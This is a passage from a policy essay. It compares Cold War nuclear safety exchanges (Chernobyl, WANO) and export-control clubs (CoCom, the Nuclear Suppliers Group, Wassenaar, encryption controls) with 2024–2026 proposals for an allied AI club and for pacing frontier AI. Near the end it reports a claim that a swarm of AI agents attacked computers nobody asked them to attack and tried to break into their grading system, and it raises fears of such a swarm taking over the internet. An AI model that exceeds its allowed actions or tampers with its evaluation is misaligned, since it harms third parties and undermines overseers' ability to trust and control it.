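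More warnings came in 1983, when engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl measured the rod effect directly. The chief designer wrote to the other plants and promised restrictions on pulling rods all the way out, but never imposed them. The IAEA report found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. People who pressed the point may also have risked their jobs. Russian Life (2016) quotes the historian David Marples on reports from the early 1970s of more than thirty design flaws, and of at least one official who lost his job for drawing attention to them.

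Western secrecy did little to cause the Chernobyl disaster. Engineers abroad had written openly since the 1960s about strong containment buildings, which the RBMK reactor lacked. The lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island were also public, and the IAEA's director general concluded that the Soviet Union had not acted on them. Soviet engineers had found the flaw in the RBMK's control rods themselves. They had no independent regulator to take it to, because until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry that designed the reactors.

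### What Moscow told Vienna

On the night of April 25, 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor prepared to test whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. The reactor's power fell much too low. Even by withdrawing almost all the control rods, they could restore it only to 200 megawatts of heat, but they went ahead with the test, which called for 700. As the turbine slowed, the pumps it was driving slowed too, and more of the cooling water turned to steam. An emergency shutdown then began inserting the rods, and within seconds a surge of power destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's experts could not establish for certain what started the surge, but thought inserting the rods had probably been decisive.

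The Soviet government said nothing in public about the Chernobyl accident until April 28, 1986, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. In August, Soviet scientists presented a long account at a conference in Vienna that blamed the operators for an extremely improbable series of violations. They did not mention the flaw in the reactor's control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and largely repeated it.

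But the Soviet scientists had handed over data on control rod positions, power level and water flow. When foreign analysts put these data into their own models, some found that steam alone could not easily produce so sharp a power surge. They proposed the rods as another cause, apparently before any Soviet expert did so publicly. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in Vienna in 1987. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers revised their verdict, putting more weight on the reactor's design. They found that several of the supposed violations had broken no rule, although they still judged some of the operators' actions severely.

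This is the best evidence for sharing safety data with rivals. Outside experts with no stake in the ministry's reputation found in about a year what the official account had left out. The same experts had earlier accepted the summary, which shows how much outside reviewers need the raw data.

### Rules for accidents and for plants

Governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It requires a country to promptly report any reactor accident whose fallout could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The convention does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, said they would report those voluntarily.

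Direct cooperation between the superpowers took longer. They had exchanged information on reactor safety for part of the Cold War, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended the exchanges. Talks resumed after the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The NRC's *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, by its historian Thomas Wellock, describes the suspicion on both sides. Soviet experts were unenthusiastic about a formal agreement when an American team visited in March 1987. In Washington, an officer stood on a chair at a meeting and told officials who favoured talks that they were ruining their grandchildren's lives. Reagan and Gorbachev overrode such objections that December. On the second anniversary of the Chernobyl accident, the two governments signed a memorandum that set up ten working groups.

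There is little reason to blame Chernobyl on the break in these exchanges between 1979 and 1985. The Soviet ministry hid the causes of the Leningrad accident from its own operators, so it would have been very unlikely to explain them to Americans.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. It covers civil power plants on land, but not submarines or military reactors. Each member must keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, which the Soviet Union had failed to do. Each must also report on the safety of its plants and answer other governments' questions about the report at regular meetings. The convention has no penalties and leaves most technical limits to each country. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland proposed stricter obligations, including improvements to old plants. The members could not agree, and in 2015 they adopted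 a declaration with no legal force instead. Of the six parts of a safety standard, rival countries accepted common rules on disclosure and incident reporting much more easily than common thresholds or enforcement.

### Why operators let rivals inspect them

The companies and ministries that ran the plants set up a separate system. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reports that 150 operating authorities from 31 countries met in Moscow on May 15, 1989, to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They wanted to exchange information faster, share a database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact. WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and a coordinating office in London. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* describes peer reviews as WANO's main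 way of sharing experience.

In a peer review, experienced staff from other plants spend two or three weeks at a site. They watch people work, compare what they see with WANO's criteria and report to the managers in confidence. An international team carried out the first review in 1992 at Paks, a Hungarian plant with Soviet-designed reactors. WANO counted its 200th in 2003. Mitchell, who has spoken for WANO, recalled travelling to Russia's Kola plant for a review.

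Both sides could accept these reviews for several reasons. Operators in different countries rarely competed for customers, and each stood to lose if an accident anywhere turned the public against nuclear power. The reviewers could not fine or close a plant, and their own plants would eventually be reviewed too. The reports were also confidential. Harold Macmillan had suppressed the Windscale report partly because publishing it could harm Britain abroad, and a private report removes that motive for hiding a fault. However, confidentiality also prevents the public from knowing whether the managers fixed the fault.

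The visitors also looked mainly at how people ran the plant. They could ask whether operators understood a limit on the control rods, or whether anyone had told them about a failure elsewhere. Nobody had asked these questions at Chernobyl, and the visitors could ask them without discussing weapons or even most of the reactor's design.

WANO is weaker evidence of cooperation between hostile blocs than its founding date suggests. Its members signed the charter when Gorbachev was already opening the country, and the Soviet Union no longer existed by the time of the first review. The war in Ukraine has been a harder test. Ukraine's plants belonged to the Moscow centre. In 2017 the Paris and Moscow centres reviewed one of them together, and World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reports that the heads of both centres later signed an agreement to move Ukraine's reviews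 to Paris. Five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, WANO's board transferred the Ukrainian operator and all its plants, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The closed Chernobyl plant also left the Moscow centre but stayed in WANO. It complained in *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* that the Moscow centre had never condemned Russia's actions. WANO's regional structure let Ukrainians stop dealing with Russians while remaining members.

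It is harder to tell whether the reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) prevent accidents, because its figures cover only the number of visits. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a WANO member at the time of the 2011 accident. A commission of 14 senior executives from 12 countries later concluded that WANO needed strengthening.

### Which knowledge could cross

Some safety knowledge in these cases had almost no military value. Fallout warnings and better methods of training operators help the countries that receive them without revealing anything useful about weapons. Knowledge of the RBMK rod flaw was also of little military use to a foreign government, despite the reactor's military ancestry. Secrecy about the flaw did far more to protect the ministry's reputation than weapons secrets.

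The detailed engineering of PALs is at the other extreme, because the safety device and the weapon share parts. Between the two are methods for guarding nuclear material, which the American laboratories discussed with China until political suspicion ended the work. In practice, governments managed the boundary by choosing what to leave out. They explained what a lock was for without sharing its circuit designs, and made rules for civil plants that did not apply to military ones. The planned American-Chinese channel on AI safety will need a similar boundary.

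The United States and the Soviet Union shared even harmless safety knowledge only under certain conditions. The United States disclosed permissive action links (PALs) on its own initiative, giving up little and needing nothing in return. Reactor cooperation required the Soviet Union to admit a failure, which it did after the Chernobyl accident proved too large to hide and under Gorbachev, who wanted better relations.

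### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The nuclear boundary depended partly on physical objects. Hearing about PALs or visiting a power plant did not give anyone the device or the reactor itself. Software is much easier to copy, so a visitor who learned a training method could use it at home the next day. Easy copying can also help safety, because a developer could adopt a rival's safety method within days or weeks, while engineers were still refitting the RBMKs years after the accident.

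A greater difficulty is that AI safety methods can improve capability. For example, safety researchers helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, which also made chatbots far more useful to paying customers. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably makes it a better product and a better military tool. A government may not want its rival to have a powerful AI that works perfectly, even if Rendall and colleagues are probably right that no government wants its rival to lose control of one. The old worry that PALs would encourage deployment applies more strongly to AI safety methods, because a PAL added nothing to what the bomb could do.

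Rendall and colleagues also expect that if one country solves the problem of control and shares the answer, others are likely to adopt it. The RBMK's history gives reason to doubt this. More than two years before the accident, its designers knew of a dangerous fault and had workable proposals for fixing it, but they delayed because the fixes were inconvenient and the danger seemed remote. AI developers also compete for the same customers, whereas the operators in WANO mostly did not, so a safety method that slowed a product down would meet more resistance.

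## Export-control clubs: CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar

While the nuclear operators in WANO exchanged advice on running their plants, governments decided in other clubs who could buy nuclear equipment. They used export controls, which require companies to get official permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. One country's controls achieve little if a foreign competitor will fill the order, so the main suppliers of weapons-related technology have coordinated theirs since 1949. Much of what they control is dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. CoCom was meant to keep such technology from the Soviet Union and its allies, but Moscow later helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement.

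### How a supplier club works

A frequency converter sets the speed of an electric motor, which can run a textile mill or spin the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a bomb. Suppose a trading company in a country with a secret nuclear programme orders a hundred converters from a German manufacturer.

1. Germany and the other members of the club have agreed on a common list of items, with technical thresholds. The manufacturer finds that its converters are above the threshold and applies for a licence.
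2. German officials decide on the application under German law. The club does not vote on it.
3. If the officials refuse, Germany sends the other members a denial notice.
4. The trading company tries a Japanese manufacturer instead. Japan has promised not to approve the sale without first consulting Germany.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) works this way for dual-use goods, according to its own description in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, calls the last step a "no undercut policy". Without it, an order Germany refused would go to Japan, and German officials who foresaw this might approve the sale themselves. Even with the policy, Japan can approve the sale after hearing Germany's reasons.

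CoCom, the Western export-control club during the Cold War, let any member block a sale. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is much less strict. Under its founding document, a member that approves a sale another has refused within the past three years only has to tell the rest within 60 days.

| Club | Years | What it covers | Moscow | Beijing | Selling what a partner has refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
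| CoCom | 1949–1994 | Arms, nuclear items, dual-use technology | Target | Target | Impossible without every member's consent |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975– | Nuclear and related dual-use items | Founding member | Member since 2004 | Consult first |
| Australia Group | 1985– | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Outside | Outside | Consult first |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996– | Conventional arms, dual-use technology | Founding member | Outside | Report it afterwards |

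### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, brought together the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. It never became a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) calls it a gentlemen's agreement, which suited governments that wanted to play down how far they discriminated against Soviet trade. Delegates negotiated the control lists behind closed doors in Paris, and every decision had to be unanimous. After China entered the Korean War, a sister committee, ChinCom, held it to even tighter restrictions. CoCom absorbed ChinCom in 1957, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*.

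CoCom members often wanted to sell items on the list. They could ask for an exception if an item had lost its military importance or the buyer seemed unlikely to use it for military purposes. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better, there were thousands of exceptions each year. One let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As Washington requested more exceptions for its companies, its partners did the same.

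The list also tended to grow. A 1976 Pentagon report argued that the know-how for making a product mattered more than the product. It favoured controls even on ordinary business computers, on the grounds that using them would better prepare people culturally for advanced technology. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to tighten limits on personal computers. The allies increasingly suspected that Washington was using a military embargo to punish Soviet behaviour in general. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and several European governments told the companies to honour their contracts.

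The best-known breach came to light in 1987. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers, which were harder for NATO to track. Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers down at first. As Lind and Mastanduno recount, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling similar machines in breach of the rules. The French government excused those sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above the limit and that CoCom "did not work very well". Like the German officials in the example above, Toshiba's managers had concluded that a refusal would only give the business to somebody else.

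### Did CoCom hold the Soviet Union back?

Most scholars think the CoCom embargo caused the Soviet Union some delay. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet purchases of Western technology Lind and Mastanduno regard as authoritative, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. The length of the delay is much less clear. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, put the American lead in electronics at two to five years. A few years later the Pentagon calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and that Soviet acquisitions had cut it to four to six. The two estimates may measure different things, but they differ so widely that neither is much use for judging the embargo.

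The Soviet Union still got much of the Western technology it wanted. In 1963 the KGB set up a directorate to acquire it, and by the early 1980s about a thousand agents were working on this. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had.

The KGB was better at acquiring Western technology than Soviet industry was at using it. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by the American Foreign Service Association, describes a 1975 survey which found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Managers risked missing their quotas if they stopped production to learn a new process. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the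 country back more than CoCom did.

ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* takes the opposite view, that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". The AFSA article offers some indirect support: Soviet officials lobbied hard against the controls, which they would have had little reason to do if the controls had no effect. In *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis on the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) also found that Soviet technology policy shifted as Western controls on computers changed. But lobbying and policy changes show only that the controls were a nuisance. All of this evidence is consistent with the controls delaying Soviet electronics by a few years, on top of a much longer delay that the Soviet Union caused itself.

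CoCom did nothing to create a standard that both sides followed, because it offered the Soviet Union no way to qualify for the goods.

### The treaty's bargain and the suppliers' rules

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, under which the IAEA inspects sites and tracks nuclear material to detect whether any has been diverted to a bomb. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The treaty lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons but commits them to negotiate on disarmament.

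India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to tighten the terms on which they sold nuclear technology. France had not signed the NPT either, so the terms agreed in London could cover a supplier that the treaty did not bind.

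In January 1978 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group sent their guidelines to the IAEA in matching letters. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978) lists the United States and Japan among the senders, along with the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany. CoCom was still denying computers to the last three. The two sides could agree on nuclear exports because neither wanted more countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

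The guidelines required a buyer to promise not to make nuclear explosives, to guard the material against theft, and to ask before reselling the most sensitive items. They also called for restraint in selling plants for enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb. But a country could still buy a reactor, let inspectors into it, and run a second plant of its own without inspection.

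Full-scope safeguards close that gap, because the buyer accepts inspection of all its nuclear activities. A committee at the NPT's 1990 review conference recommended that suppliers insist on them. The NSG had been dormant since 1978. It acted on the recommendation in 1992, after the discovery that Iraq, an NPT member, had secretly bought dual-use equipment for a weapons programme. The group made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to countries that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states, and adopted a second control list for dual-use goods. The NPT's members endorsed the condition in 1995.

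The rule began at a conference of the NPT, a universal treaty. A small club of suppliers put it into force, and a later NPT conference approved it. The NPT's members had no means of enforcing it themselves, but the suppliers could, because they controlled the reactors and fuel that other countries wanted to import.

Many developing countries still resented the club. They had agreed not to build nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and then faced further conditions that they had no part in writing. In 1994 the NSG added a principle that a supplier should approve a sale only if satisfied that it would not contribute to proliferation, even when the buyer belongs to the NPT. The current guidelines set a longer list of criteria for enrichment and reprocessing technology.

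In its description of itself, the NSG acknowledges the complaint and replies that few NPT members have ever been refused, and that nearly all refusals concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes, though it gives no figures. The reply is fairly strong legally, since Article IV of the NPT ties the right to nuclear energy to the promise not to make weapons, and Article III obliges suppliers to require safeguards. But it does not address the objection that suppliers can change the terms whenever they agree among themselves, while their customers can only accept or go without.

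### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

The objection gained force in September 2008, when the NSG gave India an exemption after heavy American lobbying. The exemption let NSG members sell nuclear goods to India's safeguarded civilian plants. India kept its weapons and its uninspected military facilities, whereas other countries had renounced the bomb to qualify for this trade. In return for the exemption, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, concluded a safeguards agreement for the civilian ones, and promised to follow the NSG's export rules and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

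Supporters could point out that inspectors gained access to more Indian reactors, and that a country with an advanced nuclear industry had agreed not to spread enrichment technology. Trade was slow to follow because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to heavy liability for accidents, which kept foreign companies away. India has only recently relaxed the law, according to ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026).

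India then applied to join the NSG itself. The group has 48 members and decides by consensus, and China has insisted that a new member must belong to the NPT. The group's own text lists membership of the NPT or an equivalent agreement only as one of the factors members should consider. Slovakia reaffirmed its support for India in June 2026, as India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach* reports, but India is still not a member. Pakistan has also applied, and if India got in first, it could block Pakistan's application indefinitely.

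China has sold Pakistan reactors that NSG rules appear to forbid, since Pakistan has never accepted full-scope safeguards. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it was already committed to building a second power reactor at Chashma. In October 2008, a month after the exemption for India, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that China would build two more. China later said that an agreement from before 2004 covered them, and then built larger reactors near Karachi. Other members objected but could not block the sales, because each government issues its own export licences. China and Pakistan had discussed more reactors before 2008, so the exemption for India may have made the sale easier to defend without causing it.

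A smaller dispute concerned the guidelines' safety exception, which allows sales to a country without full-scope safeguards if the sales are essential for the safe operation of an existing, safeguarded plant. In 2001 Russia used the exception to sell India fuel for the reactors at Tarapur, but most other members disagreed that it applied. An AI club that withheld powerful models but shared safety tools would face similar disputes and would need someone other than the member supplying the tools to settle them.

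### The Australia Group and the ban on chemical weapons

UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies, which sold the same chemicals for making pesticides and plastics. In 1985 Australia brought together a group of governments to coordinate their export controls on such chemicals. The group later added controls on biological equipment.

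The Chemical Weapons Convention came after the Australia Group, taking effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons for all its members, provides for inspections of chemical plants and commits members not to hamper peaceful trade in chemicals. Almost every country has joined. Iran and others asked why a private club should keep restricting sales to countries that had accepted the treaty and its inspections. In 1992, while negotiators were finishing the text, Australia had told them on the group's behalf that its members would review their controls, aiming to lift them for countries in full compliance, but the group never disbanded.

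One justification is speed, because nearly 200 governments belong to the convention and amending its lists of chemicals is slow. In biology, the universal treaty has neither lists nor inspectors. The Australia Group recently tightened its rule on machines that build DNA, which used to cover those that could make continuous chains of more than 1,500 bases, the chemical letters of DNA. The threshold is now 500, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

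Some critics eventually joined the clubs. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, India and Mexico once suspected the clubs of blocking their access to advanced technology but later sought membership. The charge of unfairness is also weaker for chemicals than for nuclear technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the Australia Group's members to give up chemical weapons like all its other parties, while several of the NSG's leading members still have nuclear weapons.

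### Wassenaar, with Russia inside

According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*, CoCom's members began opening it to their former adversaries in 1992. They dissolved it in 1994 and wanted Russia in its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because Russia was a large arms exporter whose sales they hoped to restrain. The United States made admission depend on Russia's conduct. In 1995 Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran, and the next year it became a founding member. It withdrew the promise in 2000 but remained a member.

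Wassenaar names no target country and leaves every licence to its members' discretion. Changes to its control list need consensus. The consensus rule caused few problems while members worried mostly about countries such as Iran and North Korea. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members were trying to keep technology from the Russian army, but Russia could veto changes to the list. Members could not agree on any significant additions for two annual cycles. Proposals on quantum computers and metal 3D printing stalled, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech*. The other members cannot expel Russia either. WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, pointed out that Russia would not vote for its own removal and values its seat as a way to veto proposals that would harm it.

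Wassenaar is only partly paralysed. At the December 2025 plenary, Russia, Ukraine and the other 40 members agreed to revise the entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and to remove underwater lighting systems, which no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Russia seems willing to allow routine updates while blocking controls on the newest technology. The Australia Group, which Russia never joined, condemned the invasion of Ukraine, according to SIPRI's 2023 yearbook.

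Like-minded governments have bypassed the veto. In September 2024 the United States imposed its own controls on a set of emerging technologies and let exporters ship them without individual licences to countries with equivalent rules. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven such countries and 24 technologies. The European Union could add to its control list only what its members had committed to control under treaties or the international clubs. In May 2025 all 27 governments told the European Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement" (European Commission, 2025). This let the Commission list quantum computers and very powerful chips without Russia's agreement. A second round in November 2026 added less powerful data-centre chips and more chipmaking tools.

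These parallel controls are quicker and remain fairly consistent with one another. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) describes the rules on quantum technology as largely harmonised but legally separate. The rules are similar partly because officials had already worked through the technical details in Wassenaar before Russia blocked the result. If experts stop using Wassenaar for such discussions, national lists may diverge. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

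SIPRI also sees a danger in controls aimed at particular countries. The clubs' older lists apply to every buyer and serve a shared purpose, such as keeping nerve gas from spreading. Outsiders have no such reason to follow a list that one bloc writes to hold back another, and each time governments use export controls as leverage in trade talks, the older lists look more suspect too.

### When the controlled item is free to copy

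All these clubs mainly controlled goods that had to be manufactured and shipped. Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them, was harder to control because it could be copied and sent electronically. CoCom had already faced a milder version of this problem in the 1980s, when the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that shops all over the world were selling.

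American law in the early 1990s treated strong encryption as a weapon. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP for free, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. Supporters also printed PGP's code as a book, since the American constitution protects the right to publish books. They shipped it to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages back into a working program.

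Companies that obeyed the law had to weaken the encryption in products they sold abroad. An encryption key is a string of binary digits (bits), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Americans could buy a web browser with 128-bit keys, while the export version used 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In 1995 a researcher in France, Damien Doligez, broke a message with a 40-bit key in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations. Criminals and foreign governments could use PGP or a product from a country without such limits, so the people left with weak encryption were ordinary foreign customers and the Americans who dealt with them.

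The United States tried to close the gap through Wassenaar. In December 1998 its members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but the agreement did not bind other countries or remove copies already in circulation. Washington relaxed its own rules in January 2000, and Wassenaar dropped the 64-bit limit that December. Encryption weakened for export remained a security risk long afterwards. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites, including the National Security Agency's, into using the old export-grade keys.

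The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption for some years, as intelligence agencies wanted. But they failed to keep it from anyone determined to have it, and they weakened the protection available to everyone else. AI models with published weights are like PGP in that determined users can get them despite controls, unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran only on their developer's computers when the United States restricted them in June 2026.

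### How the rules reached outsiders

Countries outside these clubs have often adopted their rules. During the Cold War the United States made side deals on exports with neutral suppliers such as Sweden and Switzerland. Norway is outside the European Union but copies the EU's control list into its own regulations, as Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) explains. SIPRI reports that many countries outside the clubs use the clubs' lists as the main reference for their national controls.

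CoCom's members negotiated in secret, but the NSG publishes its guidelines, so a government can declare that it follows them without applying to join. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 ordered all states to control exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments that had never written a technical control list could adopt an existing one, and the resolution made it harder to dismiss the lists as a cartel's rules.

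Access to trade gave outsiders a more material reason to meet the clubs' standards. A country that wants to import a reactor has to accept inspectors, and the American rule of 2024 exempts a country's importers from some licences if its government adopts equivalent controls. This is close to Nordhaus's climate club, in which any country that meets the standard gets the benefit. Outsiders may lose interest if the offer looks unreliable, as China did. After joining the NSG, it applied to the other three clubs then in existence: the Australia Group, Wassenaar and one for missile technology. Members doubted its record on proliferation, and the applications stalled. Since 2023 China has built up its own export controls, which go far beyond the clubs' lists, and used them to retaliate against American restrictions.

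The spread of a rule on paper is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody in the NSG checks whether a country that declares its adherence follows the guidelines. The rules were also relatively easy for the members that wrote them to accept, because a member complies by refusing some sales and keeps whatever reactors and weapons it already has. A shared safety standard for AI, by contrast, would have to restrain the members' own laboratories. The nearest precedent among these cases is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States finished destroying its own declared stockpile in 2023, but that required a universal treaty with inspectors.

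## The proposal that allied democracies build advanced AI first

Since 2024 several writers have proposed an AI club in which a group of allied democracies would deny advanced chips to its rivals, build the most powerful AI before they did, and use part of its lead to make that AI safe. CoCom's members also slowed a rival down, the Soviet Union, but they had no common plan for using the time they gained. In some versions of the proposal, members would also regulate their own laboratories, which the export-control clubs never asked their members to do.

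### Three proposals from 2024

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, described an "entente strategy" for democracies. A coalition of them would secure its chip supply, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Even a temporary advantage would help. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would offer AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer.

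The case for this plan starts from the danger that a dictatorship with AI far stronger than its neighbours' could watch its whole population, break into foreign networks and perhaps win wars quickly. Voters could not remove such a government. If somebody is going to build such AI anyway, it seems better for governments that answer to voters and courts to have it first. They could then set the terms for everyone else, including on safety. A coalition with a comfortable lead could also take precautions without falling behind.

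O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) gave safety rules a larger part in the bargain. Its title echoes President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, in which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about peaceful uses and global security. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits with countries that would otherwise go without. They would also act together to stop outsiders from undercutting them, for instance through export controls. Because the United States and its allies dominate the production of advanced chips, they could sell only to countries that accepted the rules. Calls in 2026 for an American-led standards body take up the part of the proposal about rules.

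In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) designed institutions for a similar bargain. An international agency would check how each country regulated frontier AI, and only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. Meanwhile, the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining separate projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thought it could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a giant project run by one company or one country.

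Belfield's plan gets its leverage from the concentration of the chip industry. The dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The plan also assumes that better models will keep needing far more computing power. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found much better algorithms or learned to spread training across many sites.

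In Amodei's entente, a country receives benefits in return for supporting the coalition. Belfield would let any country with certified safety rules buy chips, so China could qualify in principle, much as any country can join Nordhaus's climate club. But only allies would help train the models. To buy chips, China would have to open its laboratories to inspectors while its rivals built the most powerful AI together, and it seems to have little reason to agree.

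### Amodei's turn to pacing

Amodei still supports the coalition but has changed his mind about how fast it should move. In January 2026, he wanted democracies to move carefully but fast enough to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. Anthropic argued in a paper that May that democracies must lead and should avoid squandering their advantage in compute. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on the industry to slow down.

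Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

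Under his three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also backed tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

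In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore kept the 2024 goal but proposed a slower route to it. His company would gain commercially if Chinese competitors had fewer chips, though that does not make his argument wrong.

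In 2025, O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed a different kind of safeguard, in which developers would design AI agents to refuse to break the law. Any country could adopt this rule without joining a club.

### How a lead buys time

If the club's best laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival and its model needs four months of safety work, the laboratory can do all of that work and still finish two months ahead.

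Suppose the club's chip controls alarmed the rival's government, which spent more on its own programme and cut the lead to three months. The laboratory can drop one of its four months of safety work, or do all four and risk finishing second. If it drops the month, the club stays ahead, but its own policy has made its model less safe. If the controls had slowed the rival and stretched the lead to nine months, the laboratory could have doubled its safety work and still finished first. The argument for the entente therefore depends on whether exclusion lengthens or shortens the lead.

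ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* brings together several recent estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI. According to the research group Epoch, Chinese models have been released about seven months after comparable American ones on average. ChinaTalk would add two months, because American companies often delay releasing their strongest models. The Institute for Progress calculated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. It estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

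These figures suggest that the compute advantage is real but that half of its effect is lost. They do not separate the effect of chip controls from that of other American advantages, such as money, and they cannot be used to measure how much harder China is trying because of the controls.

ChinaTalk also disputes the assumption that a rival keeps its speed when the leader slows down. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save effort. These laboratories learn from American models after release, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, and adopt techniques that others have tested. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

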